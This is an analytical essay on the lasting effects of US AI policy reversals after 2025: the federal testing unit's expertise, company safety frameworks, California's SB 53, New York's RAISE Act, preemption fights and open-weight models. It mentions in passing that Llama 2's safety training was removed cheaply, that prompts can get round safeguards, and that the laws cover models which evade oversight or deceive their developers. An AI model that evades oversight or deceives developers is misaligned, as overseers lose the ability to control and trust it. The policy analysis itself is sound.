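An organisation can lose expertise even if nobody resigns, because people forget what they do not practise. The best-known measurements come from manufacturing. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War, and found that yards needed fewer hours per ship as they gained experience. The researchers modelled this learning by giving older ships less weight, whereas the usual model counts every ship equally. Their model fitted best when a yard lost about 25 percent of its knowledge each month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would retain about 3 percent after a year.

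That estimate was probably much too high. Peter Thompson reexamined the Liberty ship programme in 2007 and put the loss at about 4 to 6 percent a month, which leaves roughly half to three-fifths after a year. C. Lanier Benkard found a similar loss in his 2000 study of the Lockheed TriStar, a 1970s airliner. Labour hours per plane rose again when Lockheed slowed production, and Benkard estimated that the company lost 39 percent of its experience in a year.

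These studies do not by themselves show hysteresis. In Argote's model, a yard keeps three-quarters of its knowledge each month and adds that month's output. If output is steady, the yard's knowledge settles at four months' worth of production, however much it knew at the start. A yard that closed and then resumed production at the same rate would return to that level, so its loss of knowledge would be temporary.

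Departures make recovery slower. In a study of ambulance companies in Mississippi, Guy David and Tanguy Brachet (2011) found that staff turnover caused twice as much loss of expertise as individual paramedics getting out of practice. Expertise often takes longer to build than to lose because a tester can resign with two weeks' notice, while a replacement needs a vacancy, a budget, possibly a security clearance, and then months of work next to somebody who already knows the job. Every resignation also leaves fewer people to train replacements.

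An agency can regain its staff numbers without regaining the expertise it lost. In 2019 the Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and many employees left rather than move. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that staff numbers and productivity had largely recovered within about two years, but that most of the workforce was new and had less experience at the agencies than earlier staff. If the US testing unit starts hiring again in 2027, its size will be a poor measure of how much expertise it has regained.

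### When nobody is left to teach

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully write it down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers had equations, drawings and computer programs, but they also relied on judgement about when a program's answer was wrong. They had learned this judgement from older colleagues and from seeing how real tests turned out. The United States had stopped nuclear tests in 1992, so designers with that experience were going to retire without successors who shared it.

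MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long other countries took to build a bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium weapon from spies and still took about four years after the war. Britain took more than five years after deciding to build one, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original at Los Alamos. Much of that time was spent producing plutonium, so the delays can't be attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

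The US government later had this experience with Fogbank, a classified material in one of its warheads. When officials wanted more of it after 2000, they found that the makers had kept few records in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had spent $69 million solving the production problems.

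This is closer to hysteresis than the shipyards are. If a skill passes mainly from person to person, an office that falls below a certain number of experienced people may be unable to rebuild the skill on its old budget, because it must also pay for reinvention. The loss is not strictly irreversible, as the recovery of Fogbank shows.

AI testing also relies on tacit knowledge. According to IFP, a model's performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, and evaluators must experiment to find the scaffolding that brings out its full ability. They also read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. A manual can describe this work, but a new tester presumably learns it faster from someone who has done it. The US unit still had such people in mid-2026,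 including Christiano and other technical staff. It is unlikely to have reached the point that MacKenzie and Spinardi feared, although a prolonged hiring freeze would bring it closer.

### Do old skills matter when models change so fast?

A sceptic could reply that a tester's skills go out of date so quickly that there is little to preserve. Someone who learned to test chatbots in 2024 may know little about the AI agents of late 2026, and a government that wants oversight again could hire people directly from AI companies. Benkard's data give this some support, because when Lockheed introduced a new version of the TriStar, only part of the experience from earlier versions carried over.

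The sceptic is right that much detailed knowledge about testing models soon goes out of date. A prompt that gets round one model's safeguards may fail on its successor, and so may scaffolding that suited the older model. A set of questions stops being informative once models answer nearly all of them correctly. IFP expects a well-built test suite to last many years before it needs major updates, which seems optimistic given how fast models' abilities change.

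Other skills depend much less on the model. Staff need to know how to secure a model that has no safeguards, who may see the results of a classified test, and which biologists in another department can check those results. This knowledge took time to build and remains useful when the next model arrives. The same is true of the unit's relationships with companies, which its Partnerships team manages. An engineer at a developer is more likely to act quickly on a warning from testers whose earlier warnings were sound.

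Skill in test design also stays useful as models change. According to NIST's careers page, the Applied Systems team checks whether a test measures what it is supposed to and whether its results are statistically sound. Those problems are older than AI and will apply to any future model. The Frontier Assessment team works on measuring partial progress on tasks that are still too hard for a model to finish, which gives earlier warning of a dangerous ability than a pass-or-fail result. Someone straight from an AI company might well know the newest models better than the unit's staff, but would still have to learn how to run a classified test with three other agencies.

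Rapid change therefore makes stored knowledge less valuable and continuous practice more so. Testers who examine every major model update their skills as they go, whereas a team that stops for a year has to catch up on everything it missed. On this view, the end of recruitment in 2026 is more worrying than the departures of early 2025, because hiring from companies and universities is one of the main ways the unit gains current knowledge. Skills in testing for social harms are most at risk of being forgotten, because the unit dropped that work from its remit in 2025, while its national security testers have had new models to practise on since then.

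## Which reporting practices and standards outlived the rules behind them?

AI companies' duty to report to the federal government on their largest models ended when Biden's order was revoked. Most leading developers still publish safety frameworks and test results, and California now requires some of this. NIST's framework for managing AI risks also remains in use, as do most of the rules that Biden's budget office wrote for the government's own AI. Documents and legal definitions don't need paid staff, so they can outlast a change of government more easily than a team of testers can. But much of what survived was older than the order and might have existed without it.

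### What the government asked for

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) told the secretary of commerce to collect information from any company that was developing or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. A company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws. Until NIST published guidelines for such tests, these results had to include any that concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events or the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location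 and computing power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, observed in a paper that much broader worries had driven the order, such as discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs. The Commerce Department justified its proposed rule on defence grounds (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of military equipment would need to build these models into their products, so the government had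 to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It added that the government had to prepare for adversaries who might use them to develop weapons.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also controls exports, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed quarterly reports. Companies would have told BIS about large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, and answered its questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds, and noted that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year.

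Trump took office before BIS had finished the rule, and regular reporting never began, so companies had nothing to comply with. Yet the rule stayed on the bureau's regulatory agenda. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) included it in December 2024, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still showed it at the final stage in September 2025, almost eight months after the rescission. Officials may have wanted to keep the option open, or perhaps nobody had deleted the entry.

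The power behind the rule also survived. It comes from the 1950 act, and a 2012 executive order delegates it to the Commerce Department. Trump's rescission changed neither, so a later president could send companies a new survey without a new law, as long as the act remains in force. BIS presumably still has the answers to the 2024 survey, which the act requires it to keep confidential.

Safety reporting outlived the legal text behind it, but an export rule from January 2025 formally remained in effect after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The rule limited sales of advanced chips abroad and, for the first time, exports of model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that it used a computing threshold as a proxy for ability, as Biden's order had. The law firm Pillsbury has advised exporters to assess their legal exposure,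 because the government has five years to act on a violation.

### What companies still publish

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. A system card, or model card, reports the results of such tests for a particular model. Both are older than Biden's order. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September, a month before Biden signed it.

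At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. Four more companies joined later. The Paris summit opened three weeks after Trump rescinded Biden's order. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published a first framework or a draft of one around that time, although no American rule required it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories in 2025.

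Later audits measured how much these documents contain, and most of the scores were low. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers used only public information, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero.

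Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the 12 published frameworks with 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores, released in December 2025, ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The average score in the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the edition released the same month. Some of that fall comes from tougher criteria and a different set of companies, so it does not show how much disclosure declined.

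Documentation is even sparser for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, found that the developers of 25 of 30 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests.

Some companies also missed their own deadlines. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its deadline for its final framework, launched Grok 4 in July without a card, and published both documents in August. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. A system card can therefore keep its usual headings while the testing behind it becomes more rushed.

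In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold back more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, and promised regular risk reports instead. Publishing thus proved more durable than the most demanding promise in the documents, which was to stop if the risks became too great.

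### How the duty moved to the states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three laws stand for now, despite attempts in Washington to override state rules on AI.

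| | Federal duty of 2023 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Rescinded in January 2025 | In force | In force from January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Planned training runs | Report to the Commerce Department | No duty | No duty |
| Safety tests | Confidential results to the department | Public summary when a model is released | Public summary when a model is released |
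| Risks from a company's internal use of a model | No separate duty | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary every three months |
| Serious incidents | No separate duty | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Large computing clusters | Report location and power | No duty | No duty |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessments and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. A company can meet the law's disclosure requirements for a new model by publishing the details in a system card, a format that companies were already using.

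The law also requires these developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but only while it remains in the framework. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this.

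SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same words as Biden's order. SB 1047 also used them when it was before the legislature in 2024, while the order was in force. The three dangers that SB 53 covers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by an unsupervised model, and escape from human control) resemble the examples in the order's definition of a dual-use model, though in different words. Unlike the order, SB 53 also counts the computing power used to fine-tune a model after its original training, and it omits the lower threshold for biological data.

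The wording of New York's law has a more complicated history. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 counted "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", according to the text on the New York State Senate website. That phrase also appears in the Commerce Department's unfinished rule, and probably came from there. The bill added a test based on the cost of training, as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate text of the compromise has California's definition, which uses the wording of Biden's order.

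Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, found that the act repeats California's language on frameworks and transparency reports. New York is stricter on enforcement. A new office in its financial regulator can write further reporting rules, and penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations. Large developers must also file a statement that names their main owners.

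The states recreated only part of the federal duty. Neither California nor New York requires advance notice of training runs or the location of computing clusters. Federal officials could have learned about a powerful model from the 2024 reports before it existed, whereas most of the information the states require is about models already in use or about to be. But the public can now read summaries that the federal government would have kept secret.

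Late amendments weakened SB 53. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI. The law's definitions make such gaps likely. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone or leads to catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can count only if this materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe.

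California's government has since tried to go further. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen incident reporting and to consider mandatory outside audits (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Two new laws deal with auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. In December, the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Ziosi expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

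SB 53 also allows for renewed federal regulation. California's emergency services office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. The federal incident-reporting plans of October 2026 could eventually lead to such a rule. The state's technology department must also review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and take federal definitions into account. This review matters because more efficient training could keep a very capable model below the definition's threshold of 10^26 operations.

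### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. The framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system and deciding who is responsible. Congress had asked for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in the last weeks of Trump's first term. Its survival is therefore not a lasting effect of the order.

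The order did extend the framework's reach. It required the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, and required agencies to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines compulsory. It also led to a companion document for generative AI, which NIST published in July 2024. The rescission removed the instruction to work towards compulsory guidelines but did not withdraw the companion document.

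Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed keeping the framework but editing it. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the plan encourages NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The original framework gives these subjects little space. One section asks organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion when managing AI risks, while the 2024 companion gives more attention to false information and environmental costs. Deleting all of this would probably leave the basic method intact. The committee's paper, written for a January 2026 hearing, reported progress on several of the plan's other proposals, such as remotely operated laboratories, but none on these edits.

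In December 2025, NIST added to its guidance with a preliminary draft that applies its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Mahoney and Thelen call this kind of addition layering. It also matches AISI's shift from social harms to security.

Texas's AI law, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, gives companies a defence against some claims if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's companion for generative AI or a similar framework. A Republican state gave legal weight to a document written under Biden's order, five months after Trump rescinded that order. Because the law refers to the latest version, federal edits can carry over to Texas, and a company there could eventually get the same protection by following a version that no longer mentions misinformation.

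### Two memos on the government's own AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10 in March 2024 to govern how federal agencies use AI. In January 2025, Trump ordered the office to revise it within 60 days. The office replaced it in April with M-25-21, which kept most of the original structure.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Every agency names one within 60 days | Every agency keeps or names one within 60 days |
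| Governance boards | Required at large agencies | Required at large agencies |
| Inventory of AI uses | Every year, mostly public | Every year, mostly public |
| Uses that need extra care | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required by December 2024 | Required by April 2026 |
| Checks for discrimination | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
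| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
| Appeals | Required where practicable | Required where appropriate |
| Choice to opt out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | No requirement |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer may grant them | The chief AI officer may grant them |

The chief AI officers are a fairly clear holdover from Biden's policy, because his order created the post across the government. Under M-25-21, their job now includes promoting the use of AI and removing obstacles to it, as well as managing its risks. The inventories began earlier. Trump ordered them in December 2020 and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, so the second Trump administration was continuing a policy of the first.

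The definition of high-impact AI comes partly from the old memo, M-24-10. Both definitions apply when a system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An official who had learned to classify systems under M-24-10 could have used much the same reasoning a year later.

The minimum practices lost more than the table suggests, because agencies had barely begun to apply them. By the end of 2024, agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI, of which 227 affected rights or safety, and most of those had received extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 then gave agencies another year to comply. A benefits agency could therefore keep using a risky system for about 16 months after the original deadline without completing an impact assessment, and after that it no longer had to check separately for discrimination.

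### Would companies have reported anyway?

Reporting may have survived because the order changed what companies and other governments do, or because companies had their own reasons to report. Companies had published safety test results before the order, and they continued afterwards. They had no established habit of announcing planned training runs to the government, and no comparable public practice has replaced that federal duty since it ended. This fits the second explanation, that companies mostly kept the reporting they already wanted to do.

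Sunk costs are a weak explanation for why companies would keep a reporting practice after its rule ends. A firm that has already paid for a reporting system loses little by keeping it, but the sums here were small. If 15 companies had shared the 5,000 hours that BIS estimated, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. That is too little to tie a large company to a practice, and the quarterly system never started. Safety tests cost far more, but a developer must pay for them again with each new model, so it saves money whenever it stops. Sunk costs are more plausible in federal agencies, which had appointed their AI officers and set up their boards before M-25-21 was issued. But the White House also told agencies to keep the officers, so habit alone did not preserve the post.

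Federal purchasing has given companies a newer reason to publish. A July 2025 executive order from Trump tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The House Science Committee notes that developers may show neutrality by releasing information such as evaluations. In December, OMB guidance included model and system cards among the documents agencies could request from vendors. The administration had cancelled the duty to report, but now let agencies ask for some of the same documents when buying models. This came too late to explain the frameworks of February 2025, but it may help to explain why companies kept producing cards in 2026.

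There is less evidence about insurers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, offers cover for AI agents that meet a standard based partly on NIST's framework. Other insurers sought to exclude AI risks from their policies, which gives customers no reason to adopt any standard. Neither response shows that insurance changed what the largest developers publish.

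The evidence is strongest for copying by other lawmakers, because the texts can be compared. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, in wording that matches the order's exactly. California is unlikely to have arrived at that number independently, because other thresholds were reasonable. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, which is ten times lower. The order almost certainly shaped who must report, but it had less influence on what they report. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as good practice, though some did not report consistently or in enough detail.

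Copying also makes it harder for companies to stop these practices. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, since most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. European law has a similar effect, so it is hard to isolate the influence of either. A framework written in 2026 may satisfy California, the European Union and a promise made in Seoul.

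Reputational pressure probably explains some of the timing of model cards. Google and xAI both published missing cards only after public criticism, when no American law required them to. But both companies may simply have been late, and OpenAI never issued a separate card for GPT-4.1 despite the same pressure.

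## What does a period of deregulation leave behind?

Testing agreements, company frameworks and agency AI officers survived the 2025 reversal. The deregulation that followed has also had lasting effects, and several would make it harder to return to oversight. Nobody can withdraw the AI models that developers have released openly, and Congress may yet pass a lasting ban on some state AI laws. But the same period produced voter anger and new state laws, which make a return more likely.

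### An order aimed at the states

Preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that seeks much the same result without either. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It directs the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. It also directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

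The FTC asked for comments on a draft statement in July 2026. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued at each step that the administration has no power to override state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A later president could revoke the order and disband the task force in a day. Some effects could last longer, because the order directs agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that sign a binding promise not to enforce their AI laws while the grant runs. A state that signed would stay bound after the order was revoked, unless the agency released it.

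### What happened in Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered AI used in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing, and would have required companies to assess the systems' effects and prevent discriminatory results. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state law Trump's order singled out.

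Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on 24 April. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Three days later, a judge approved a pause in enforcement that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had requested. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. According to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, the new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must still tell people when AI is involved in a decision and explain decisions that go against them, and people can ask for a human review.

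The loss of Colorado's old law is a fairly clear case of hysteresis. No court ever ruled on whether the law was constitutional, yet even if the next president withdrew the December order and every lawsuit under it, the law would not return unless Colorado's legislators passed it again.

The pressure was one cause among several. McDermott reports that technology companies, business groups and even some consumer advocates had criticised the law since 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once. Polis had set up a group to rework it in 2025 and, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, had publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules. Colorado might well have weakened its law without the lawsuit, though probably not within five weeks.

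A court ruling could have had a more lasting effect. xAI and the Justice Department also argued that the law's disclosure duties violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. If the Supreme Court accepted that argument, neither a new president nor an ordinary act of Congress could reverse the decision, and similar disclosure duties in other states would be at risk. McDermott expects xAI and the department to challenge the replacement law too, so the question may return to court.

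### Why preemption by statute would last longer

Both chambers of Congress must pass a new statute to repeal an old one, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. The president must then sign the new statute, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so they can block a preemption bill. If the outgoing Congress had already passed one, they would have needed Trump's signature or many Republican votes to repeal it. New AI regulation must also survive a veto, according to Londono (2026) in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

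Several bills would preempt state law. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this ban could cover the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the bill would override a separate California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Preemption also faced opposition from the right, including from the Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter".

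In July the same sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. After the November elections, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in place. That would do little to hinder a return to oversight, and it would raise the minimum in states with weak laws or none.

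These bills would also create federal oversight, as would a Senate draft that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September. Preempting state rules has become one of the concessions needed to pass a federal safety law. The risk is that the federal duties would be easier to undo than the ban on state rules. A president who disliked the duties could stop enforcing them at once, just as Biden's order lost its force in a day, but the ban would stay in place until Congress repealed it, leaving states with no power to fill the gap.

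The June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) contains a partial remedy. State attorneys general could request the audit reports on large developers and sue developers that broke the audit rules. But the head of the federal testing unit would license the auditors, so an administration that granted no licences could still stop the audits. The audit duty would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date on the ban on state rules limits the damage from a bad bargain, because states regain their powers even if Congress does nothing.

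### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without the developer's help. The developer can stop offering the files, but it cannot delete other people's copies, and the licence may prevent it from revoking permission to use them. For example, OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users an irrevocable right to copy and modify them.

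Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot keep its safeguards in place. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A future rule that models must refuse certain requests would therefore have little effect on copies already in circulation.

Once a popular model has been openly released, the release cannot be undone. A government can rehire testers or pass a law again, but it could not find and destroy every copy of the model. A returning regulator would have to regulate something else, such as the companies that make DNA to order or rent out computing power. Newer models will reduce the commercial value of the old copies faster than their danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030.

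It is much less clear that deregulation caused these releases. Biden's order did not prohibit them, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Chinese developers publish their weights regardless of US policy. Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged open models, so it may have led to some additional releases. But only releases that a stricter government would have stopped count as residues of the reversal. The June draft lists the release of weights as a change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Such a rule would help with future models but not with those already released.

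### Investment made under light rules

Data centres are also hard to undo. A company that has built one can't get its money back if stricter rules reduce what the centre earns, so it will keep running it and has a strong reason to fight the rules. In his December order, Trump credits his administration's policies with "trillions of dollars of investments". If that figure were right, many companies would have such a reason.

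Stock markets provide some evidence that investors had counted on light rules. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the November elections and attributes the fall to the new Congress. But share prices move for many reasons, and we cannot infer from a fall in price which data centres owners would have left unbuilt under stricter rules. Resistance to new rules would also depend on what they require. Tests and published reports cost little compared with a large data centre, so most owners could accept them. A limit on how fast companies may train new models would threaten the income that justified building the data centres, and owners would probably resist it fiercely.

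### Campaign groups and their money

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The next month, supporters of light regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). It began with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors. The network wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

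The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

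The AI industry's election spending had poor results in November. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. Democrats did well generally that year, so these results don't prove that AI money hurt any candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) had reported in October that the groups were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

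Election wins and losses may be the wrong measure of such a group. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the groups' aims as punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules. If this works, its main effect is to deter lawmakers from introducing bills, which can't be seen in election results. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, its donors could quickly provide more, and its staff have now been through a full campaign. A government that tries to restore oversight in 2029 will face an organised opponent that did not exist when Biden signed his order. It will also have an organised ally in Public First, as long as Anthropic and its other donors keep funding it.

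### A word that officials avoid

The institutes had a political reason to drop "safety" from their names, and some of that caution has carried over into legislation. The FRONTIER Act's full title mentions risk, transparency, evaluation and reporting but not safety. The June draft would write the name "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" into law.

This is probably the weakest of the political residues, because AI safety has returned as a subject even where the word "safety" has not. The same draft defines "critical safety incidents" and would have the testing unit develop tools to detect and label synthetic content, a task the unit lost in 2025. Candidates in New York were happy to campaign on AI safety. The word seems to be a liability mainly inside the executive branch, where a programme's name can determine whether it survives a budget review.

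### Why a rule that may not last has less effect

Suppose a new law requires AI companies to manage certain risks. A company can build a thorough compliance system or a basic one. Either will spare it some fines and emergency repairs later, but only if the law stays in force.

| | Thorough system | Basic system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost now | $10 million | $3 million |
| Later costs avoided if the law survives | $24 million | $12 million |
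| Net gain if the law is certain to survive | $14 million | $9 million |
| Expected net gain with a 50% chance of repeal | $2 million | $3 million |

The thorough system costs $7 million more than the basic one and avoids $12 million more in later costs if the law survives. It is the better choice if the law is secure, but a 50 percent chance of repeal cuts the expected extra savings to $6 million, which makes the basic system better. The thorough system is worth building only if the law's chance of survival is above seven-twelfths, or about 58 percent.

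Suppose a government repeals the law and its successor restores it unchanged. Companies have seen one repeal and may expect another, so they build the basic system where they once built the thorough one. Penalties alone would change their decision only if the thorough system saved them more than $26 million, compared with $19 million when the law was secure. The same law therefore produces less compliance after a reversal, and a government that wants the old result needs a tougher one.

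The economist Dani Rodrik made a similar argument in 1991 about market reforms in developing countries. Investors who doubt that a reform will last have good reason to wait, so even moderate doubt can act like a heavy tax on investment. Waiting can also make the reform less likely to last, because companies that have spent little on compliance lose little from repeal, whereas those that have spent a lot may prefer a rule that their less careful competitors must also follow.

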